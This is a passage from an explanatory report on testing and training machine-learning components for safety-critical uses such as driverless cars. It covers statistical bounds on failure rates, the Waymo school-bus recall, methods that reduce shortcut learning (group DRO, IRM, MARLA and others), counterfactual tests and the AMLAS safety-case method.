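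By Kalra and Paddock's estimates, that is enough to tell whether the fleet has 20% fewer injuries or reported crashes than human drivers. For a fair comparison, researchers also need human rates from the same streets, because the US-wide rates cover every kind of road, driver and weather, while the driverless cars work only in certain areas.

The driverless cars' 245 million miles are far too few for a precise comparison of deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about 2.7 deaths over that distance. Even if the driverless cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be 1.2 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If each car drove as many miles per week as in late 2025, a fleet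 of that size would take about 16 years to drive 11 billion miles.

A low overall crash rate is also an average, so it can hide a hazard just as an accuracy of 99.5% can. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls of its whole fleet on the same day because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These situations are so rare that serious faults in handling them would barely change the number of crashes per million miles.

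### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, and that test conditions represent operation.

The independence assumption easily fails for video. SMIRK may produce at most one false detection per thousand images, so the rule seems to require 3,000 images without one. At ten images a second, that is five minutes of video, which could all come from one quiet country road. Nobody would accept the result as evidence about other roads. If whether the detector fails depends mainly on the drive, the relevant sample size is the number of drives. For 30,000 images from 60 drives without a false detection, the upper bound is then 3/60, or 5%, instead of one in 10,000.

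Over-fitting to the test set removes the randomness that the calculation depends on, so the 30,000 demands must have had no influence on development.

Reliance on shortcuts can make tests unrepresentative and failures dependent. Suppose the detector relies on shadows and passes 30,000 independent trials with different people, all in sunshine. The bound of one in 10,000 is valid for sunshine but does not limit the miss rate under cloud. If the car spends 30% of its time under cloud and misses half the people it meets there, its overall miss rate is at least 15%, or 1,500 times the bound. These misses will also cluster in time, because all the cars in a city's fleet run the same software and are under cloud on the same afternoons.

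Each software update restarts the count of miles driven. Waymo's August 2025 software, for example, was in wide use for only about nine weeks, from mid-September until the company finished replacing it on 17 November. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record gives an upper bound of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, 15 times the human rate. Evidence from earlier versions can still count, but only if the developers have good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. That is hard to argue for a retrained network, because two networks with equal test scores can rely on different features.

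### Weighting failures by operational use

Test conditions do not have to match operation exactly if the testers know how the two differ. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. With $w_j$ now standing for the share of condition $j$ in operation, and $p_j$ for the failure rate measured in that condition, the estimated failure rate in use is

$$p = \sum_j w_j\, p_j$$

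Suppose a detector's test covers 10,000 pedestrians, most of them in daylight.

| Condition | Pedestrians tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 70% |
| Clear night | 900 | 45 | 5% | 28% |
| Fog | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |

The detector missed 155 people, or 1.55%. Weighting the results by use raises the estimate to 2.5%, because night-time encounters make up a far larger share of the car's use than of the test set. Weighting also lets testers include a much larger share of people in fog than the car will normally meet, then give those cases less weight in the final figure.

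*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to classifiers by estimating the probability that a model misclassifies an input drawn at random from operation. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, then estimates how likely each region is in use and what share of its inputs the model gets wrong, counting slightly altered versions of an image as well as the image itself. Dong and colleagues tried it on standard data sets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Testing by operational profile was already established for conventional software, but they knew of only two recent studies that had explicitly used it to test learned components.

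Assessment testing estimates reliability, while debug testing looks for as many failures as possible. If engineers choose 1,000 difficult scenarios and a self-driving car fails 100 of them, it will not necessarily fail in 10% of situations on the road. Targeted tests are good for finding faults, but their results can predict the failure rate on the road only if someone knows how often each scenario occurs there.

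One objection is that nobody knows the profile well enough. If the manufacturer sells the car in a city where fog accounts for 10% of use and clear days for 62%, the estimated miss rate rises from 2.5% to 4.0% with no change to the detector. Dong and colleagues propose continuing to monitor and re-estimate the key quantities during operation. This can correct the weight of fog, but a condition that has never appeared in the data has a weight close to zero, so the estimate omits its failures until the car encounters it.

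The method divides images into regions and has to assume that all inputs in a region have the same correct answer, because nobody can label every altered image. The regions must therefore be small, and checks inside them will detect sensitivity to slight changes in pixels. Removing a person's shadow changes many pixels greatly, so an image without the shadow falls in a different region. If the development data contain no such images, the method may not reveal that the component relies on shadows.

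Weighting by frequency also brings back the problem of the crouching people. They make up 0.5% of the images, so eliminating all 20 misses among them improves the estimate only as much as eliminating 20 harmless errors elsewhere. Dong and colleagues note that the same statistical reasoning applies if testers count only the failures that matter for safety. That removes the harmless errors, but dangerous failures can still be concentrated in a few people or situations, so a manufacturer would need a limit for each important subgroup as well as one for the total.

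### The Waymo school-bus recall

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended to let children on or off, other vehicles generally have to wait. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo described the fault in a recall filing of 10 December, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

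Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The rule about priority vehicles predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Testing the rule and the prediction method separately might therefore have revealed no fault.

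Waymo left the form's field for describing the cause blank, and its filing does not attribute the fault to over-fitting or to a spurious feature. So the case is useful here only as an example of what validation can miss.

The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use. Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in such events and identified the fault in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after validation it described as successful. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

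Twelve citations in about 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles on ordinary roads would have had a 6% chance of producing an event that led to a citation. The event on 22 September led to no citation, so there were more events than citations, but they were still rare per mile. A test built around a stopped school bus could have found the fault much sooner, if it ran long enough to check that the car stayed stopped.

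The incidents continued after November. Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, so some of these cars may not yet have had it. That does not explain the later incidents, which brought the district's count to 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

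At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this incident, and a software test that supplied correct answers from the assistant would not have revealed the problem.

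In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, it did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

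Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, so a longer period after the fix could contain more incidents even at a lower weekly rate. All the later incidents could also have happened before the end of March. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

Waymo's reply would be fairly strong evidence of improvement if citations were a reliable count of violations. Austin had recorded about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. If schools were open for about 20 weeks between March and early November 2026, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the earlier rate. This assumes that the district's cameras and the police caught violations as reliably as before, and that Waymo's software did not change materially during those months.

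## Training methods that reduce over-fitting and reliance on spurious features

Because tests can miss a shortcut, developers also try to stop models from learning one. The standard remedies for over-fitting usually leave shortcuts in place. Methods that remove them need extra information, such as which images contain the spurious feature or which hospital each scan came from.

### Regularisation and early stopping

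Regularisation discourages a model from fitting details of its training data. Weight decay, the most common form, adds a penalty on the size of the parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|^2$$

A penalty on large parameters discourages a model from fitting individual noisy examples, because fitting them tends to require large parameters. Early stopping has a similar effect, because networks usually fit common patterns before exceptions. Both methods need only a validation set, which developers use to choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ or the stopping point. Both can also prevent useful memorisation of rare cases.

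A shortcut is a real pattern in the data, so these methods don't remove it. In the earlier example, the outline is right 90% of the time in the development data and the shadow 95%. A linear model fitted by squared error gives the outline a weight of 0.32 and the shadow 0.67. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights shrink to 0.27 and 0.35. The shadow has the larger weight at every value of $\lambda$, so the model follows the shadow whenever the two cues disagree, and it is still right only half the time in operation.

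Stronger regularisation can lower accuracy in the rare groups where a shortcut fails. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network on the Waterbirds photographs, where the background is the shortcut. With the usual settings, the network was 60.0% accurate on its worst combination of bird type and background. This fell to 21.3% with much stronger weight decay and to 6.7% with early stopping, although average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. The regularised networks could no longer fit every training image, and their errors were concentrated in the rare groups, which added least to the average loss.

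### Augmentation and more varied data

Augmentation alters training images in ways that should not change the right answer, for example by cropping, mirroring or recolouring them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal", because a feature that changes at random while the label stays the same no longer predicts the label. Suppose the shadow predicts the label with 95% accuracy and the outline with 90%. If developers digitally add and erase shadows at random in a share $q$ of the images, the shadow's accuracy becomes $0.95(1-q) + 0.5q$, which is lower than the outline's once $q$ exceeds about 11%. Deleting past motion from a driving model's training examples works in the same way.

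To use augmentation against a spurious feature, developers have to know what the feature is and be able to change it convincingly. If erasing a shadow leaves visible traces, a network can learn to ignore shadows in edited images but still rely on them in unedited ones. Augmentation can also damage a core feature. Recolouring a pedestrian's coat is harmless, but recolouring a traffic light or mirroring an arrow sign changes its meaning.

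Collecting images on overcast days would have the same effect as editing out shadows, without leaving traces of editing. Collecting more images from the same sunny track would instead make the learner more likely to choose the shadow over the outline. With 100 such images, the outline has about a 7% chance of appearing more accurate than the shadow by luck, and with 1,000 that chance is close to zero.

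Training data from new sources can also introduce new shortcuts, as happened when Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from hospitals with different pneumonia rates. Developers therefore need to check how common each label is in each source.

### Minimising the worst-group loss

If developers know the spurious feature, they can divide the training data into groups, such as people with shadows, people without shadows, and empty roads with and without a shadow. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

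$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

Ordinary training favours the shadow because using it gives a lower average error. But a model that relies on the shadow is wrong about every person without a shadow, so its worst-group error is 100%. A model that relies on the outline has a 10% error in every group, so group DRO favours the outline.

Sagawa and colleagues introduced a practical training procedure:

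1. Give each group the same weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to $q_g$.
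5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are four groups and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the loss stays at 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others, 100 updates per group raise the high-loss group's weight from 25% to 69%.

With the usual regularisation, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on the CelebA photographs, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing to correct. Strong weight decay or early stopping made group DRO work, although the same measures had harmed the rare groups in ordinary training. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the team tuned each method. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction.

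| | Ordinary training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On the two image datasets, sampling the groups equally was enough to achieve most of the improvement.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and small groups are still easy to over-fit. Waterbirds, for example, has only 56 training images of water birds on land. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, makes training focus more on small groups. In one comparison on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Group DRO can also put most of the weight on a group that is hard for any model, such as people in dense fog, even though further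 training barely improves performance on it.

The method also does not protect a group that nobody listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that every division into groups contains at least one group that is unsafe to omit. If that group is omitted, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. Not every omission does harm. When they tested group DRO on online comments with labels for only one identity at a time, such as Muslim, worst-group accuracy across all identities was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training.

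### Invariant risk minimisation

Developers who don't know the spurious feature may still know where each example came from. They usually shuffle the data from all sources together, which hides any relation that varies between them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep the sources apart and call them environments. Their method, IRM, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version is

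$$\min_\Phi\; \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's score and $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$. The gradient shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is under-confident or over-confident there, and the penalty is positive.

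*Invariant Risk Minimization* tests its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The model must decide whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training therefore favours colour, and it reached 17.1% accuracy in the test, compared with 66.9% for IRM.

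This result depends heavily on $\lambda$. A model that relies on colour with 85% confidence incurs a penalty because it is over-confident in one training environment and under-confident in the other, whereas a model that relies on shape with 75% confidence incurs none. But the colour model's penalty is only about $0.015\lambda$ and its loss is 0.28 lower, so its total is lower when $\lambda$ is below about 19. Developers who tune $\lambda$ on validation data from the training environments would not choose a larger value, because colour is more accurate there.

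Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz confirmed that IRM's advantage depended on how they chose the settings. On their version of Colored MNIST, which uses each environment in turn as the test, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when they chose the settings using the training environments. IRM did clearly better, with 70.2% against 58.5%, only when they chose the settings using data from the test environment, which a car maker preparing for unknown conditions does not have.

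IRM also needs the spurious feature to be more reliable in some environments than in others. If every town in the training data is equally sunny, shadows are equally reliable everywhere and the penalty does not detect them. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers linear models but not deep networks. It can require about as many environments as there are inputs, although two were often enough in their experiments.

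### Retraining the last layer

Networks that have learned a shortcut often still represent the core feature, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this fact in a method called deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. In a balanced set, the shadow no longer predicts whether a person is present, so the last layer must give more weight to the outline. Worst-group accuracy was about 93% on Waterbirds and 88% on CelebA, similar to group DRO.

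Retraining takes little computation, and only the small set needs group labels. But the rarest group limits the size of that set. If the developers have only eight images of people without shadows, a balanced set of four groups can contain at most 32 images. Retraining fails if the frozen layers never learned the core feature.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

The original papers compared their methods with versions of ordinary training that other researchers could improve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training and eight specialised methods with the same networks, the same augmentation and the same number of attempts to find good settings. They used seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each domain in a collection, they trained models on the other domains and tested them on that one. They trained 45,900 networks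 in total.

When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. They suspect that ordinary training did so well because of a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and reported better results than all the recent specialised methods on the same benchmark.

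This is consistent with the earlier success of group DRO, because these tests used domains as the groups, rather than combinations of the answer with a known spurious feature, and scored methods on average accuracy. Methods that perform equally can also all perform poorly. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models trained the ordinary way were right 47.2% of the time, and those trained with the best specialised method were right 49.3% of the time.

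Safety-related data often contain a strong shortcut and very few exceptions to it. Delzer and Bender (2026) recreated this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Eight of their nine tests used 800 training images and 200 validation images, including only eight training images and two validation images from each rare group. They tried five corrections on networks that had already learned the shortcut.

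Three of these use methods for explaining a network's decisions. One finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. Another retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. The third generates counterfactual images, which are originals altered just enough to change the network's answer. If a teacher judges that the correct answer has not changed, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The table gives averages over the nine tests, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

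| Correction | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the shortcut's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising sensitivity to it | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Adding counterfactual images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The ranking deserves some caution. Bender helped to develop the counterfactual method, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. In one test on tissue images, the counterfactual method reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Last-layer retraining had no held-out images, and in most tests the network already classified the balanced set perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to correct.

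On average, even the best method was wrong about more than a third of the images in the worst group, far above SMIRK's 7% limit.

With two validation images per rare group, developers can hardly tell a good correction from a bad one. A model that classifies half the images in a group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both validation images right, so about five out of 20 such models would look perfect. Group labels were another obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them automatically by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. This worked well when the shortcut was background brightness but produced no usable labels when it was a person's gender.

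Group DRO has therefore worked when developers know the shortcut, can label the groups and have enough examples that contradict the shortcut. Last-layer retraining also needs such examples in held-out data. IRM has been less consistent. In Gourabathina and colleagues' tests with partial group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 71% on chest X-rays, compared with 42% for ordinary training, but only 45% on records of heart patients, where ordinary training reached 91%.

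### Rank-constrained adaptation

Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, a correction that needs no group labels and uses the network's mistakes to identify its weaknesses. The developers train a network on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%. They weight each held-out example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. If $\gamma$ is 4, an example with $p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.9$.

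The method then finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted examples vary most in the network's last layer of features. If $e(x)$ denotes those features, $V_k$ the chosen directions and $f(x)$ the original scores, the corrected scores are

$$f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

Training adjusts only the small matrix $A$, so the correction cannot change how the network responds to anything outside those directions.

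Without group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Restricting the adjustment to a few directions seems to matter, because adjusting the whole last layer with the same weights gave a worst-group accuracy of only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on the X-rays. Last-layer retraining without group labels performed similarly to MARLA, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 75.8% on the X-rays.

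MARLA cannot correct a weakness that causes no errors in the held-out data. If every person in that data casts a shadow, a network that relies on shadows to detect people will look confident and correct. Wrong labels also cause trouble, because MARLA can give a mislabelled image as much weight as an image of a real person whom the network missed. Like other last-layer corrections, MARLA cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned.

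### Selecting causal features

For data with named variables, such as medical records, some researchers recommend using only inputs that cause the outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) developed invariant causal prediction to find these inputs. The procedure fits a regression on every subset of the inputs and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. Under the method's assumptions, these inputs are very likely to be direct causes. However, the number of subsets doubles with each extra input. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the procedure also tended to reject real causes.

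The argument for using causal features is based on worst-case error. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all the environments that someone could create by intervening on the inputs without changing how the outcome depends on its causes. A predictor minimises worst-case error across these environments if and only if it uses only the outcome's direct causes.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used all available features with predictors that used only causal ones. They examined 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, the predictors with all the features were more accurate, both in the original domain and in new ones. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy when the domain changed.

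An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how both conclusions can be right. An input $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, which in turn causes a second input $X_2$, as an infection causes a fever:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

Let $X_1$ and the first noise term each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the second noise term have variance 1. The developers fit both predictors to data with $\sigma^2 = 10$.

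| Conditions in use | Mean squared error, $X_1$ only | Mean squared error, both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 10 | 0.9 |
| $\sigma^2$ rises to 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| $X_2$ stuck at 0 | 10 | 18 |
| $X_2$ stuck at 100 | 10 | 8,283 |

If the population changes but $X_2$ still reflects the outcome, as in the second row, the predictor with both inputs is far better. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that the shifts in their data were mostly of this kind. But that predictor can fail badly if something breaks the link between $X_2$ and the outcome, such as a faulty sensor or a drug that suppresses fever.

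Average accuracy alone does not determine which predictor is safer. If $X_2$ is stuck at 100 in fewer than about one in 900 cases, the predictor with both inputs still has the lower average error, even though its predictions in those cases are typically off by about 91 units. A developer should keep all the inputs if the requirement covers average performance under familiar shifts. If the requirement must also hold when a sensor fails, the developer needs to drop that sensor's input or detect the failure separately.

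Strict causal selection, which keeps only features that cause the correct answer, makes little sense for images. A pedestrian causes both the outline and the shadow in a photograph, so this method would reject both, even though the outline is a core feature.

### Constraints from experts

Experts can sometimes rule out a dangerous pattern without any data on where it fails. They can remove an input, as with the asthma variable, but the remaining inputs may still reveal its value. Checking those inputs one at a time can miss this. If eleven inputs each agree with the removed variable 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them matches it 92% of the time. A better check is to train a second model to predict the removed variable from all the remaining inputs.

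Developers can also use a monotonic constraint, which prevents the output from falling as a risk factor increases. In an additive model, they fit the curve for that input so that it never slopes downwards. In a decision tree, they reject any split that would reverse the order. The constraint needs an expert who knows the right direction, and it fixes only the direction. For example, the quadratic model of stopping distances already rises with speed, but its prediction at 30 m/s is 17 metres too short.

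A proxy can also undo a monotonic constraint. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have heart disease, and doctors treat them so intensively that only 5% die, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that 90% of the heart patients and 10% of the others take a drug that has no effect on the death rate. If the developers prevent the model from lowering its predicted risk for heart disease, the best fit ignores heart disease and uses the drug instead. It predicts a risk of 7.5% for patients who take the drug and 9.9% for those who do not, so most heart patients still appear safer than average. If the developers apply the same constraint to the drug, the model predicts a risk of 9.5% for everyone, and heart patients no longer falsely appear safer than average.

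In an interpretable model, doctors can instead correct the curve for heart disease, just as they can for asthma. The edited model will probably score worse on the ordinary test set, because the outcomes in that set reflect intensive treatment.

Deep networks have no curve for an expert to edit. The closest equivalent in Delzer and Bender's comparison is to remove the direction that represents a shortcut. The expert has to supply examples with and without the spurious feature, and the repair can damage a core feature that lies in a similar direction. If developers retrain the network afterwards, they need to keep the layers before the repair frozen. Otherwise those layers can learn to represent the same shortcut in a new direction, which the repair does not remove.

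## Testing, monitoring and safety arguments

Developers who have tried to remove a shortcut need a test that can show whether the model still relies on it. More images from the original source won't show this, so testers have to use images from a different source or alter the ones they have.

### Data from other places, times and vehicles

A random split puts the same streets, seasons and cameras on both sides. Testers can instead keep a whole town, year or camera model out of training. Suppose the obstacle detector's developers train one version for each way of splitting their film:

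| Held out of training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Random frames | 1% |
| All frames of some people | 4% |
| One town | 5% |
| The most recent year | 5% |
| One of two camera models | 15% |

The rise in the miss rate from 1% to 4% comes from near-copies of people in the training data. The 15% miss rate with the second camera suggests that the detector depends on something specific to the first camera, such as its colours, but the second camera may simply take worse pictures. To find out, the developers can train a version on film from both cameras and test it on new people filmed with the second. If it still misses about 15%, the second camera's pictures are harder, but if it misses only 4%, the earlier version had over-fitted to the first camera.

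The number of towns matters more here than the number of images. One held-out town gives only one sample, so developers should hold out each town in turn and look at the worst result. But if every town was sunny when they filmed it, no split by town will reveal that a detector relies on shadows.

### Subgroups from the hazard analysis

The National Academies recommend a catalogue of scenarios that covers the whole operating domain, with a separate accuracy target for each scenario. For the obstacle detector, engineers would start from the hazard "the car fails to brake for a person" and ask who could be in the way and what might hide them. The answers include people who are crouching or in wheelchairs, and conditions such as low sun and heavy cloud.

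*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six conditions for testing a stop-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each condition has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. Under the exact version of the rule of three, supporting a miss rate of at most 5% in every combination would take 59 independent signs per combination, all detected, or about 102,000 signs in total.

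About 20 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of levels, but they can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine. Paterson and colleagues therefore also ask experts for known hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test changes only one feature of an image and compares the outputs before and after. Suppose testers erase the shadows from 200 photographs of people. A person detector finds 196 people in the originals but only 150 in the edited versions, missing 48 it had found before and finding two it had missed. Differences between people cannot explain the drop, because each person appears in both sets.

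Editing the photographs might itself cause the detector to miss people. As a control, the testers can erase a patch of road of the same size elsewhere in each photograph. If the detector then misses only three people, the shadows are responsible for most of the effect. Filming the same person on the same spot in sun and under cloud avoids editing, though the light on the rest of the scene changes too. Testers should also add shadows to empty roads, since a detector that relies on shadows may mistake them for people and make the vehicle brake.

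*UNMASK* (2026) includes a cheaper screening test, designed for text classifiers, that needs no edited examples. It looks at cases where the suspected cue is present but the correct answer contradicts it. For shadows, it would compare

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\text{reports a person} \mid \text{shadow, no person})$$

with the same rate for empty roads without a shadow. If the detector reports a person in 48 of 400 images with the shadow of a post and in 4 of 400 without one, the difference is 6.3 standard errors, far too large for chance. But the first 400 images also contain posts, which look a little like people. *UNMASK* uses the screen only to decide which cues deserve a counterfactual test.

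### Explanation methods that look for shortcuts

Testers can change only the features they think of, but explanation methods might suggest others. The most familiar kind produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

Saliency maps can miss a shortcut when the cue it relies on is absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training photographs. It often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, highlighted mainly the sheep. Similarly, if a network relied on shadows to detect people, a map of a person without a shadow could look just as reassuring. Tracing the sheep mistake back to the training images that influenced it revealed the patch.

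The National Academies compare both kinds of explanation to debuggers, which are useful but labour-intensive. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) adds that most studies inspect maps one image at a time and assume that a person can see the cue. Two studies from 2026 tried to make the search more systematic.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five image datasets in which they had deliberately linked the answer to another attribute, such as hair colour to gender. They compared the saliency maps of three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the attribute. They counted a region towards the shortcut where the first and third maps agreed more than the second could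 explain. They then grouped images with similar maps, measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, and used those rates to rank the other half by risk.

The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the collection and the type of network. A random 20% would contain about 20% of them. These figures are shares of errors found, not detection rates for shortcuts, and the team had to know the suspect attribute beforehand. When two networks were trained in the same way, their riskiest 20% had only 26% to 53% of the images in common.

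Hiding the regions that the method had marked narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 11.8 percentage points for one network on chest X-rays. But on tissue images from different medical centres, it widened the gap by up to 9.7 points. The team suggests that shortcuts in the tissue images, such as staining and colour, are spread over the whole image, so no single region contains them.

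In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested whether a method could identify shortcuts in words. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another sound. Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find the most influential ones, then uses six audio-language models to describe what remains. It keeps descriptions that recur across clips and on which at least three of the models agree.

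| Target and accompanying sound | Average recall with it | Average recall without it | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No clock |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method identified three of them. With only four cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring was generous. A classifier trained on clean clips passed if the list of descriptions included the right sound, whatever else was on it. For clean applause, the list also included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". An auditor who didn't already know the answer would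 have to investigate all three. The crowd noise may be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels.

A method of this kind can suggest what to test next, but if it finds no shortcuts in a detector, that is weak evidence that the detector has none.

### AMLAS, from safety requirements to deployment

Test results should form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, and developers go back to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, and Paterson and colleagues explain it with an invented stop-sign detector.

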